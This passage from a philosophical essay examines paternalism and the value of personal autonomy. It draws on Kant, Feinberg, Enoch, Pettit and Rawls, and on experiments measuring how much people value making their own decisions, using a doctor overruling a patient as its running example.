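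These parents only nag. Mill let anyone plead with an adult about her private affairs, so Darwall asks more of people than Mill did. On Darwall's view, a doctor who brings up the operation at every appointment, after his patient has asked him to stop, may already be failing to respect her.

The two ideas can also require different actions. Suppose a surgeon's colleague plans to operate on a patient against her will, but would be shocked into abandoning the plan if he saw the surgeon do the same to a different patient. There will be one forced operation whatever the surgeon does. If only the amount of interference matters, the surgeon has no more reason to hold back than to go ahead. But if his own patient has a claim against him, he has a reason to hold back, because her claim is about what he does to her, not about the total. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. Darwall allows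 that other considerations might outweigh them, and the utilitarian Richard Yetter Chappell denies that valuing autonomy supports such constraints at all.

Darwall also thinks the distinction explains why many economists and utilitarians stopped measuring how people feel and started counting what they prefer. He finds counting preferences implausible as a theory of welfare. An environmentalist may care intensely about the state of the planet centuries after her death, but it is hard to see how she could benefit that much from it. He suspects that counting preferences appeals to us because we think people should have something like a vote on matters that concern them. If so, some people who hold the desire view have confused a person's claim to have a say with what benefits her.

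### Paternal government

Immanuel Kant made a similar complaint about governments in *On the Common Saying* (1793). He imagines a ruler who is benevolent towards his subjects in the way a father is towards children too young to know what is good for them. The subjects have to wait for him to decide how they should be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because the subjects of a paternal government have no rights, so everything they have is a favour, however well they live. The phrase sounds like an exaggeration, since some rulers have starved and tortured their people.

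Kant's alternative is that each person may look for happiness in whatever way she thinks best, provided that she leaves others the same freedom. He doesn't rely on Mill's claim that people are good at finding it. For Kant, people owe one another respect because each of them can govern herself by reason, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that capacity doesn't depend on anything particular about a person. A patient who decides foolishly has it as much as one who decides wisely. (Kant was less generous about political power. The same essay denies the vote to women and to men who work as servants.)

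Kantians often conclude that paternalism towards competent adults is always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think overruling an adult treats her as a means to her own good. Paternalism also usually involves force or deception, which strict Kantians forbid even to stop one person from harming another. It would be strange for them to permit either to stop people from harming themselves. But most of us would lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding, and anyone who would needs a different reason not to lie to a patient for her own good.

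### Personal sovereignty

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, borrows the idea of sovereignty from international law and proposes that we think of a competent adult as sovereign in the way a state is. A sovereign state runs its affairs by right, whereas a region with home rule does so only because the central government allows it, and the government can withdraw that permission. A competent adult likewise has the sole right to decide matters within her own domain, which includes her body, her privacy, her property and the decisions that shape her life, such as whether to marry, which career to enter and whether to have children.

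Operating on a woman against her will violates her sovereignty. If she wants to be sterilised and a surgeon is willing to do it, a state that forbids the operation because it thinks her imprudent violates her sovereignty too. Feinberg says her consent is both necessary and sufficient, as long as no one else's interests are directly involved.

Feinberg uses Mill's distinction between decisions that mainly affect oneself and decisions that directly affect others to set the limits of a person's authority over her own life. His example is a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and gets up fresh for work the next day. The man spends less than he might, neglects his talents and makes his colleagues sad. Feinberg compares interfering with him to one country invading another because the other wasn't doing enough to stimulate the world economy, or because it made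 its neighbours sad.

The comparison between a person and a sovereign state fails in one respect, but the difference strengthens the person's claim to authority over her own life. If a state starts to exterminate part of its own population, its neighbours may intervene, because the victims are people with rights of their own. A kidney has no rights, so a person who has one removed doesn't wrong it, and nobody may intervene on its behalf.

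Like Dworkin, Feinberg thinks that Mill's appeal to people's good can't support an absolute ban on paternalism. A view like Wall's, which balances the right to decide against a person's good, can't support one either. In an earlier essay, Feinberg had defended a different view, that the right to decide is as basic as a person's good and takes priority over it, because the life she may be damaging belongs to her alone.

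On this view, the size of the benefit doesn't by itself give the doctor the right to operate. Suppose a man offers a woman $1 million for a house worth $300,000. She would be much better off selling, and he is free to tell her so, but if she refuses, he can't take the house and leave her the money. Raising the offer to $2 million would strengthen her reason to sell, but he still wouldn't have a right to the house. Similarly, ten years without pain are a better reason for the patient to agree than one year would be, and a better reason for the doctor to try to persuade her, but she still has the authority to refuse. The thousands of later decisions that the operation would let her make are also a benefit she may turn down.

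Feinberg admits he can't prove that people have this authority over their own lives. He hopes readers will recognise it in the attitudes they already hold, especially towards themselves.

### Sovereignty and living by one's own values

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes *sovereignty*, which is having the last word over one's own life, from *non-alienation*, which is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. The two usually go together, but he gives an example in which only sovereignty is at stake. His daughter, worried about his health, sometimes keeps hold of the salt at dinner. He can tell her that he understands the risk, but that it's his body and his life, and he wants the salt. If she still won't pass it, she offends against his autonomy by violating his sovereignty, although none of his deep commitments is at stake.

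Living by one's commitments can conflict with making one's own decisions. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch, 2023) gives an example in which Enoch is deeply committed to a diet but about to give in to a dessert, and his son takes it away. Enoch's life now fits his commitments better than it otherwise would have, but his son has taken the decision from him, even though he had insisted on having the dessert.

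Enoch applies the distinction to patients who need a blood transfusion. A conscious Christian Scientist refuses one because of her faith. Forcing it on her would violate her sovereignty and make her life depart from her deepest commitments. Another conscious patient refuses out of an anxiety that he doesn't identify with and wishes he didn't have. Forcing the transfusion on him would violate only his sovereignty, so it is less serious, though still a problem. When patients like these arrive unconscious, the doctor has no decision to override, but still has a reason not to give the Christian Scientist blood that doesn't apply to the anxious patient.

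Doctors who overrule patients often say, "You'd agree if you were thinking clearly." That may be a good answer to the worry about alienation. If the patient's refusal really conflicts with everything she cares about, an operation might bring her life closer to her own values. But it doesn't address the worry about sovereignty. If the decision is hers and she has made it, it doesn't matter that she would have decided differently in other circumstances. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent here to offering a thirsty man hypothetical water.

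If the patient who refuses the operation stands by her reasons, forcing it on her violates both values. If the doctor finds that she is really acting on a fear she disowns, only one of the two objections to operating remains.

How much protection this gives her depends on whether sovereignty matters in its own right. Enoch acknowledges that having the last word may matter only because people who have it usually live by their own values. If so, a doctor who knew her values better than she did could overrule her without taking away anything important. According to Enoch, the philosopher Mikhail Valdman denies that this kind of control has any value. Enoch replies by challenging anyone who agrees with Valdman to watch a scene from the comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and insist that the hostess's autonomy is in no way compromised. This reply, like much of the case for sovereignty, relies on how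 it feels to watch someone being overruled, and a sceptic will say that the feeling is just pride.

### When hurt pride is accurate

Feelings can be accurate or inaccurate. Fear of a dog is accurate if the dog is dangerous, and in that case the frightened person has more to worry about than her fear. Hurt pride can also be accurate or inaccurate, because the person who feels it thinks that someone has treated her as less than she is. If she is right, she has suffered a loss beyond feeling bad.

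P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives the example of a man who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you. It may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Resentment is therefore a response to the attitude people show towards us in what they do, not to pain.

The doctor may find this reassuring, because he has only good will towards his patient. But Strawson also describes an "objective attitude", in which we stop arguing with a person and start thinking about how to manage, cure or train him. We often take this attitude towards someone who is deranged, and it can be kind. A sane adult who discovers that her doctor has taken it towards her can accept that he means well and still resent it, because she thought they were discussing her treatment while he was working out what to do about her.

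Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong build their accounts of paternalism around this sort of insult. According to Darwall, Shiffrin argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that the worst thing about paternalism is that someone puts his judgement in place of another person's, as if he were her trustee, and so fails to treat her as an equal. She considers this worse than the restriction of the person's freedom for her own benefit. On Quong's definition in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), a paternalist tries to benefit someone because he doubts her ability to make the right decision for herself, even when she has the relevant information. Quong thinks this is wrong, at least on the face of it, because citizens should regard one another as able to form and pursue their own plans.

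These accounts explain some reactions that an account based on freedom has trouble explaining. Suppose a woman asks her brother for a loan, and he gives her a grocery voucher instead because he assumes she would waste the money. She may be right to feel insulted, even though she has more options than before she asked and he had no obligation to give her anything.

They also explain how someone can be wronged without feeling it. If a doctor lies to his patient and she never finds out, her pride isn't hurt, but he has still treated her as someone who can't cope with the truth about her own body. Thomas Hill takes this further in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). He describes a wife who always defers to her husband, and does so happily, because she believes this is a woman's proper role. In Hill's view, she doesn't understand that she has the same moral standing as her husband. A little more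 pride would make her see her situation more accurately.

John Rawls gives pride a different kind of importance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He lists primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which a rational person wants whatever else she wants, and says that self-respect is perhaps the most important of them. A person with self-respect is firmly convinced that her plan of life is worth carrying out and confident that she can carry it out. Without self-respect, nothing seems worth doing, or we lack the will to do it. People find it hard to keep this conviction when others treat them with contempt, so Rawls thinks a just society has to secure the conditions for self-respect, mainly by giving everyone equal rights.

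Rawls's argument shows that a ruler who damages people's self-respect takes away something they need for almost everything else. But Rawls treats self-respect as a benefit, which a large enough gain might outweigh. A doctor could accept his argument and still operate without permission on a confident patient whose self-respect would easily survive. Joel Feinberg's account of rights, which Darwall quotes, instead connects self-respect to claims. Feinberg says that being able to claim things as our due allows us to "look others in the eye" and feel like anyone's equal. On that account, the patient's self-respect consists partly in knowing that the doctor needs her permission.

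### The kindly master

A person can lack authority over her own life even if nobody ever overrules her. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is so kind, or so easily charmed, that he never interferes. The slave gets up when he likes, works at what he likes and goes where he likes. Pettit says the slave is still not free, because he can do all this only as long as his master is happy to let him. He would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you.

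Pettit calls this condition *domination*, which means being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices as he pleases. It usually affects how people behave. A slave who depends on his master's good mood will watch for changes in it, flatter him and keep awkward opinions to himself. But Pettit thinks the slave is dominated even if his master is so even-tempered that none of this is necessary.

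Someone can also interfere with you without dominating you. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If you ask for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because she is following instructions that you gave and can withdraw. Pettit thinks that a government can likewise restrict people without dominating them if they have enough control over what it does.

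A ruler can't make his subjects free by being benevolent. He may leave them alone because he knows that people enjoy making decisions, but then they have only what Feinberg would call home rule. Kant made the same point about subjects who depend on their ruler's kindness. To make them free, the ruler would have to give them the power to challenge his decisions and remove him. Similarly, a patient whose doctor never overrules anyone is less secure in a hospital that would let him overrule her than in one that forbids it, even if her treatment is the same in both.

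Colossus has a point when it says that a computer's rule hurts human pride less than rule by other humans, because people don't resent the weather for ruining their plans. But in Pettit's terms Colossus is much more like a master than a storm because, unlike the weather, it decides what is good for people and changes their lives accordingly.

Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter object that Pettit confuses freedom with status. They argue that if a master will certainly never interfere, his slave can do everything a free man can do. If there is some chance that the master will interfere, the slave is less free to that extent, which the ordinary idea of freedom as non-interference can explain. Pettit answers that on their view a prisoner could make himself free by flattering his jailer until the jailer left the door open. He thinks a person who has to ingratiate himself to get something hasn't been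 freed by getting it.

Kramer could reply that the prisoner is freer with the door open, and this seems right. But the prisoner's position still isn't a good one, because he can do what he wants only with someone else's permission, and people who care about their standing have a reason to mind that. A harder problem for Pettit's view is that almost anyone could be overpowered if enough other people joined forces. If that counts as domination, even the citizens of a good democracy are dominated. Pettit therefore needs to treat domination as a matter of degree, and to say that laws and customs reduce it enough by making such an attack difficult.

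### Vanity, rank and true judgements

Pride is often a poor guide to whether someone has been wronged. A surgeon may be furious when a nurse points out that he is about to operate on the wrong knee, but she has not insulted him. Aristocrats have felt humiliated when they lost their exemption from taxes, but their hurt pride did not show that they had suffered an injustice.

Many people also want to be admired more than others, and they can't all succeed. In an office of ten people, only one can be the most respected. A ruler who tried to satisfy everyone's wish for rank would fail, so he might reasonably give that wish little weight. He could still count the hurt of ranking low, as he would any other unpleasant feeling. Economists have used a field experiment to put a price on pride and shame.

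The patient can answer that she isn't asking for rank. One test is whether everyone could have what a proud person wants. All competent adults can have the final say over their own bodies at once. The aristocrat's exemption was worth having only because other people paid. The surgeon with the wrong knee wants immunity from correction about somebody else's body, which isn't his alone to decide about. This test doesn't prove that the patient has a right to decide, but it shows that her complaint needn't be vanity.

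A harder objection is that the doctor's low opinion of her judgement may be true. People do make bad decisions about operations, and he has seen hundreds of patients. If his evidence is good and his conclusion is correct, it is odd to say that he wrongs her by believing it. Enoch rejects Quong's account and others on which paternalism is wrong because it involves a problematic belief about someone's competence. The dessert example shows another weakness in such accounts. Enoch agrees with his son that he is weak-willed and that the dessert is bad for him, so his son's opinion of him is no lower than his own, but his son still shouldn't take the plate.

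The best reply is that the insult lies in how the doctor acts on his belief. A chess master can tell a beginner that she plays badly, and she may even be grateful. But if the master moves her pieces for her, she has a complaint, even if every move is better than hers would have been. Her complaint is that it was her turn, and it doesn't depend on her being good at chess.

This reply defends the insult account by making it depend on authority. The beginner's annoyance is accurate because the pieces are hers to move, and the patient's hurt pride is accurate only if the decision is hers to make. Her feelings can't establish that she has this authority. But the doctor can't disprove it by pointing out that she would lose "only" her pride, because whether her pride is only a feeling depends on whether she has the authority to decide.

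### Trivial and catastrophic choices

If a person does have authority over her own life, its limits are hard to state. Feinberg says that sovereignty is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters violates its sovereignty, and so does a squadron of jets over its capital, though the jets are more serious. A person who is sovereign over everything that mainly affects herself would then have an absolute right not to wear a seat belt. Most people find this hard to believe, since a belt takes two seconds to fasten and may save her life.

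Feinberg advises liberals who want to accept seat-belt laws not to describe them as small violations of autonomy, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh autonomy in more important matters too. He advises them instead to define autonomy more narrowly, so that it protects only the decisions that shape a person's life. This would protect the patient, whose body and next ten years are at stake. But it would not protect Enoch's choice to have salt, which seems to be his business even though very little depends on it. Perhaps people do have authority over trivial choices, but a weaker authority that a law can override for a good enough reason. This would allow the balancing that Feinberg wanted to avoid, though only for choices that matter little to the person making them.

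Another objection compares protecting a man from himself with protecting other people from him. We may grab a man's arm to stop him from breaking a stranger's leg. Grabbing it to stop him from breaking his own leg interferes with him just as much and may prevent an equally bad injury. *How wrong is Paternalism?* argues that neither well-being nor autonomy adequately explains why we should treat the two cases differently, and that paternalism which interferes with a person's autonomy isn't always wrong all things considered. On Feinberg's view, the cases differ because only another person's sovereignty can count against the man's own. The stranger is sovereign over his own leg, but nobody else has a claim to the man's leg that he could violate by breaking it.

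Derek Parfit raises a doubt about that answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Our connections to our distant future selves may be so weak that we should think of those selves a little as we think of other people. Parfit concludes that we ought to prevent anyone from doing to her future self what it would be wrong to do to someone else. On this view, the patient's refusal would impose ten years of pain on a later self who can't yet object. But that later self will remember making the decision, and she may still endorse it. It also isn't clear why the doctor should speak for her, when the patient is much more closely connected to her than he is.

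The objection is strongest when the stakes are enormous. Imagine a woman who calmly refuses a one-second injection, although without it she will spend 50 years in agony. If her authority is absolute, a doctor must not give it to her against her will. Many people who believe in rights would say that rights hold only up to a threshold, beyond which a catastrophe may override them. This differs from weighing autonomy against other goods. Suppose, as before, that making the decision is worth as much to the patient as two years without pain. Someone who weighs the two would force an operation on her if it gave her three years without pain. With a threshold of 20 years, a doctor couldn't force treatment on her to spare her three years of pain, or even ten, but could do so to spare her 50 years of agony.

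The number 20 is arbitrary, and it seems strange that a few extra weeks of relief could turn a serious wrong into a duty. A defender can reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between day and night. A more serious problem is that thresholds make most sense when other people are in danger. If a city will be destroyed unless someone violates one man's rights, the inhabitants have their own claims to weigh against his. But only the patient will suffer the 50 years of agony, so no one else has a claim to weigh against hers.

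Soft paternalism offers another response. Almost anyone who refused such an injection would be confused, terrified or ill, and a doctor who suspects this may intervene until he finds out. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg argues that the standard of voluntariness should rise with the danger. A patient who accepts decades of agony would therefore need to show far more about her state of mind than one who declines a plaster for a cut.

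A doctor may treat the refusal itself as proof that a patient is incompetent, and so overrule her for her own good while claiming to respect her. To avoid this, he needs evidence of confusion or illness other than his disagreement with her. A cut-off for competence is also odd, because a patient just above it has complete authority, while one just below it, who is almost as competent, may have an operation forced on her. A better view is that even a patient who falls short has some claim to have her wishes respected, which grows stronger as her choice becomes more voluntary.

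None of this permits the doctor to operate on a patient whose judgement is sound and who has good reasons by her own standards. Because the pain she is choosing is severe, he could insist on a delay and a second opinion about her state of mind. If she is found to be of sound mind and still refuses, he could overrule her only by arguing that a choice may be overridden when its harm passes some threshold, and that ten years of pain passes it. Someone who believes that there is no such threshold for choices that harm only the chooser would tell him to accept her refusal.

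## What experiments show about the wish to choose

Varelius thought he was reluctant to let experts make his important choices only because he doubted they would choose well. If everyone is like this, a patient who wants to decide about her operation wants only a good result, and would happily leave the decision to a doctor she trusted completely. Asking people whether they like being in control won't settle the matter, because control usually helps people get what they want, so even someone who cared only about results would say yes. Economists have therefore tried to measure how much a person values making a decision as a means to good results, and then to see whether she will pay more than that to keep the decision for herself.

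### The delegation game

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) uses a game with two players, a principal and an agent. One of them runs a risky project, and the principal starts with the right to run it. Whoever is in charge chooses between two versions of the project. In most games, one version pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. The person in charge also chooses a level of effort up to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. More effort costs more, and only the person in charge pays for it.

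Both players privately write down what they would do if they were in charge of the project, and the principal also names the lowest effort she would accept from the agent. If the effort he wrote down is at least that high, he takes over; otherwise she keeps control. Her best policy is to name the effort at which she would be equally content to keep control or hand it over. If she names a higher one, she risks keeping control when she would rather have given it up, and with a lower one she risks the reverse. This is true whatever she expects the agent to do, so distrust of him shouldn't affect her answer.

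In one version of the game, the principal gets 220 points if her preferred project succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if the project fails. If she runs her project with an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If the agent runs his with an effort of 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. A principal who cared only about her average winnings would therefore set the minimum effort she requires of the agent at 40. If she sets it at 60, she won't hand over the project unless doing so is worth at least 154 points to her on average, so she seems to value control at 18 points.

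Real principals may dislike risk or care what the agent earns, so comparing averages isn't enough. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's own decisions into pairs of lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs and chances she would have faced by keeping the project. The delegation lottery had those she would have faced if the agent had only just met her minimum. Nobody told her where the lotteries came from, and neither involved handing a decision to anyone. For each lottery, she named the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of playing it. If she doesn't care who decides, the two sums should be equal, because her minimum was the point at which she was indifferent between keeping the project and delegating it. If she values control for its own sake, she will have set her minimum high enough to make up for losing it, so she should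 name a higher sum for the delegation lottery.

Principals valued the delegation lotteries an average of 16.7% more than the control lotteries across ten versions of the game. The premium grew with the money at stake. It was also larger when the two players' interests were more closely aligned, which would be odd if principals were only protecting themselves from a selfish agent.

Other researchers have found similar premiums. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) reports a premium of 17.0% from a repeat of the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports premiums of 13% to 25% in France and Japan, depending on the country and on who or what played the agent.

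But the method measures the premium indirectly, as the gap between answers a principal gives in two parts of a long session. A principal who set her minimum too high because she misjudged the game would look the same as one who valued control. Ferreira and colleagues themselves call the set-up fairly abstract and demanding.

### Betting on oneself and paying to choose

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet either on themselves answering a quiz question correctly or on a partner answering a different one correctly. Because people tend to overrate themselves, the researchers first asked them how likely each answer was to be right. Going by those estimates, participants who wanted only to make money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. Participants actually bet on themselves in 64.9%, giving up 8% to 15% of their expected winnings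 on average.

Participants varied widely around the average. In the working version of *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), the most common premium was zero. A little over a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and a few would pay to have their winnings depend on the partner. To test whether people were avoiding the partner because they knew less about him, the researchers gave some participants his score on an earlier quiz and the share of people who had got his question right. This made little difference.

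Someone who bets on her own quiz answer is relying on her ability, and may do it out of pride in being clever rather than a wish to choose. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) describes an experiment in which ability played no part. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. One gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. The other gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which a computer adjusted from round to round to find the size at which she had no preference. With the prize set at that size, she could then choose between the two lotteries herself or let a stranger choose for her. Since she liked both equally, choosing for herself could not get her a lottery she preferred.

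Of the 1,422 people who took part online, 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose, and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value on average, and those who wanted the stranger to choose would give up 9%. The average premium for choosing across all participants was 5.0%. Some participants contradicted themselves in the first ten rounds, so the computer may have misjudged when they were indifferent. But the average premium was 5.6% among the half or so who were highly consistent, so confusion doesn't seem to explain the preference for choosing.

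Ten points were worth less than a penny, so participants gave up less than 10p on average. They may have cared very little about choosing in general, or they may have cared much less here than they would about their jobs or bodies, because the choice was between two gambles they had never seen before and liked equally. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium grows with the stakes, which slightly favours the second explanation, although their larger stakes were only double the smaller ones.

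Freundt and colleagues can't rule out that people who pay to avoid choosing like leaving things to chance, and see the stranger's choice as something like a coin toss. They also can't rule out that people who pay to choose simply dislike having the lottery picked in a way they can't predict.

Similar preferences are found well beyond students and online volunteers. Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that people in nine countries widely preferred to make their own choices even when it brought them no benefit, although the countries differed starkly. The preference was stronger in people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity. A country's individualism didn't predict the strength of the preference, but nine countries are too few to say much about culture.

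In *Freedom counts* (2025), 4,902 people in ten countries compared option sets as spectators, and an overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake. Spectators don't feel hurt pride when someone else loses an option, so their answers are harder to attribute to pride than those of a principal guarding her own project. They also gave up nothing by answering as they did. Most of them ranked the sets by how many options they contained, a method that counts fifty nearly identical cars as a great deal of freedom. So either most people disagree with Sen about worthless options, or they were using a simple rule that they would abandon if they saw its implications.

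### Independence, power and self-reliance

Philosophers who value self-determination disagree about why it matters. Pettit objects to being at another person's mercy, while Hurka thinks it is good to determine for oneself what happens. Ferreira and colleagues tried to find out which of these reasons, if either, motivates people. They distinguished the wish not to be affected by other people's decisions (independence) from the wish for power over others and the wish to carry out one's own decisions (self-reliance).

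They ran the delegation game in three forms. In the first, the agent was a person, as before. In the second, a computer program replaced him, so the principal had no other person to be independent of or have power over. In the third, the program made the agent's decisions, but a person with no say received the agent's payoffs. The principal could then still affect another person's earnings, but no other person could decide hers.

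Principals in France and Japan didn't value control more when they faced a human agent than when they faced the program that acted for one, which suggests that they weren't seeking independence. Having power over somebody's earnings didn't significantly increase the premium they placed on control either. Principals who faced only the program still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan, or roughly €0.90 and ¥120. The researchers had expected independence, power and self-reliance all to matter, but concluded that only self-reliance did.

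That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because each form of the game had only 41 to 58 principals in each country, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ferreira and colleagues mention that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different game, found that people did pay for independence, though not for power. Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could hand the choice to a coin toss instead of a stranger, and the average premium fell by half. It seems that many people mind losing a choice to a person more than losing it to a coin. But 46.7% would still pay to take the choice away from the coin, and because a coin can't dominate anyone, fear of being dominated can't be their reason.

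Colossus claimed that people's pride suffers less under a machine than under other humans. The coin toss results support this a little, but the delegation game results don't. French principals valued control about as much when paired with a program as when paired with a person, and Japanese principals valued it about twice as much when paired with the program.

Buffat and colleagues studied shared decisions by putting 30 pairs of participants in the role of principal and having each pair agree on every decision through an online chat. Overall, the pairs valued control at 17.6%, as much as individuals did. But the 21 pairs in which neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up valued it at only 8.6%, while the other nine valued it at 38.7%.

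The researchers think that conflict made the pairs cling to control. But nine pairs are very few, and the wish for control could instead have caused the conflict, since a person who badly wants control is more likely to quarrel over it and feel excluded. If the researchers are right, a patient who has worked out her treatment with her doctor as a partner may care less about having the last word than one who has had to fight him for it.

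In all these experiments, people could keep the decision if they were willing to pay for it. Nobody took it from them without asking, which is what the patient complains about. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, reports an experiment closer to her case. An agent decided how much of his money to pass to a principal, who could either leave the choice to him or insist on a minimum. Agents gave less on average when principals insisted on a small minimum than when principals left them free. Most of the agents who reacted badly said that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. The patient has the same two complaints against her doctor, insult and lost control, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

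### Whether choosing makes people happier

*The Inherent Reward of Choice* (Leotti and Delgado, 2011) reports an experiment on whether choosing is pleasant in itself. People in a brain scanner saw one symbol when they could pick between two keys and another when a computer would pick for them. Picking a key themselves didn't improve their chances of winning money, but they said they liked the symbol for choosing better. That symbol also produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain that responds to rewards such as food and money. The brain activity alone would be weak evidence of pleasure, because that region responds to other things too, but it fits with what people said they liked.

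The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, think that everyone has a psychological need for autonomy, competence and close relationships. They think people do badly when these needs go unmet, much as they do without vitamins. They define autonomy as acting for reasons one endorses, so a person can have it with few options and a lot of help.

One objection is that this need may be particular to Western cultures. In Iyengar and Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), white children in the United States spent longest on puzzles they had chosen themselves, but Asian American children spent longest on those they believed their mothers had chosen. A defender of the theory can answer that a child who trusts her mother may fully endorse her mother's choice. This is Varelius's point about delegation, and it seems right, but it makes the theory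 harder to test, because almost anyone who obeys happily could count as autonomous.

In a 2003 study, Chirkov and colleagues asked students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed their culture's customs. Those who did so for reasons they accepted as their own reported greater well-being. In 2015, Chen and colleagues published a survey of about a thousand young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those who felt more autonomous reported greater well-being, and the connection was just as strong in people who said they didn't particularly want autonomy.

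On the desire view, people who want autonomy should benefit most from it, so that last result counts against explaining its benefits only in terms of satisfied desires. But all these figures are correlations between answers to questionnaires. Cheerful people may describe their lives as freer, and poor health can reduce both a person's control over her life and her happiness. Freundt and colleagues also found that people's scores on standard questionnaires about autonomy and control were unrelated to how much they would pay to choose. The feeling of running one's own life, which may be good for people, therefore seems to be different from the preference that economists measure.

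### The nursing home

To find out whether control improves people's lives, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, did this in a nursing home in Connecticut. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there. They could choose which evening to see a film, and each could pick a plant to look after. He told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. The staff assigned these residents a film evening and gave each a plant, which the nurses watered.

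Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of the residents given more responsibility had improved, while 71% of those on the other floor had declined. Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and found that 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the other 44. They first reported that such a difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but in 1978 they published a correction to their calculation. The numbers of deaths were right, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

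Textbooks often describe the study without mentioning the correction. The correction doesn't affect the improvement seen after three weeks, but that result has other problems. The researchers compared only two floors, so any other difference between them could have affected the result. Residents on the floor given more choice also got a rousing speech and a living thing to care for, either of which might have helped them even without the added choice.

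In an experiment also published in 1976, Richard Schulz had students visit elderly residents of a retirement home. Residents who could decide when the visits took place did better than those whose visitors turned up at random, but no better than those who couldn't decide and simply knew in advance when their visitor would come. The benefit may therefore have come from predictability, which a considerate ruler could provide without giving up any control. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents up, they found that those who had benefited from the visits declined after the visits stopped, so giving people control as an experiment and then taking it back may leave them worse off.

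### When choosing makes things worse

Some psychologists think people would often be happier with less choice. In another study by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), shoppers at a food store passed a table with either 24 jams or 6. More of them stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 such experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect of almost zero. Some experiments had found that a large choice put people off, and others had found the reverse. A 2015 meta-analysis by Chernev and colleagues found that a large choice was more likely to put people off when the options were hard to compare and when people didn't know what they wanted.

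These findings do little to justify the doctor in overriding the patient's choice. A shop that offers too many jams has a reason to stock fewer, but not to choose for the customer. The patient also has only two options and knows which one she prefers.

*Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) compared American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In France, doctors usually decided whether to withdraw it, while in the United States the parents did. The American parents felt worse afterwards. In related experiments, people who imagined making such decisions themselves also felt worse than those who imagined doctors making them, yet they resented the idea of having the choice taken away. A hedonist would say that the French parents had the better arrangement. On the desire view, the American parents at least got something they wanted,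 and whether it was worth the distress depends on how much they wanted it.

Patients also differ in how much they want to choose. In an American survey that Levinson and colleagues published in 2005, 96% of people wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. A doctor who made every patient decide would be ignoring what about half of them wanted. But the survey doesn't justify assuming that a patient who has refused an operation would rather have the doctor decide.

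### The price of pride and shame

A ruler might leave pride out of a calculation of costs and benefits simply because he has no figure for it. Butera and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, showed how to measure it. In their experiment, some members of a YMCA, a charity that runs gyms, would have their attendance over a month revealed to the others taking part. Before the month began, the researchers asked members what they would pay to have their attendance announced, or to keep it private, for each number of visits they might make.

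The prospect of publicity made people exercise more. Members would pay to have a good record announced and to keep a poor one secret, and the researchers found the same pattern in charity fundraising experiments. So publicity benefited those who did well and harmed those who did badly, even though it encouraged all of them to do something useful.

A hedonist has to count hurt pride like any other pain, and he could include such prices in his calculation. But a rich member can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same embarrassment, so a ruler who added up dollars would give more weight to the feelings of the rich. The experiment also concerned pride in looking good beside other people, and nobody at the YMCA overruled anyone. The patient might feel very differently about a doctor operating on her against her will than about missing a month at the gym.

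### From a price to a value

Economists say that control has intrinsic value when people will give up more for it than they expect to gain from having it. Their willingness to do so is good evidence that many people want control for its own sake, and so that Varelius's explanation of his own reluctance doesn't fit everyone. Whether having control makes them better off is a separate question, as it is for someone who pays extra for a lucky seat.

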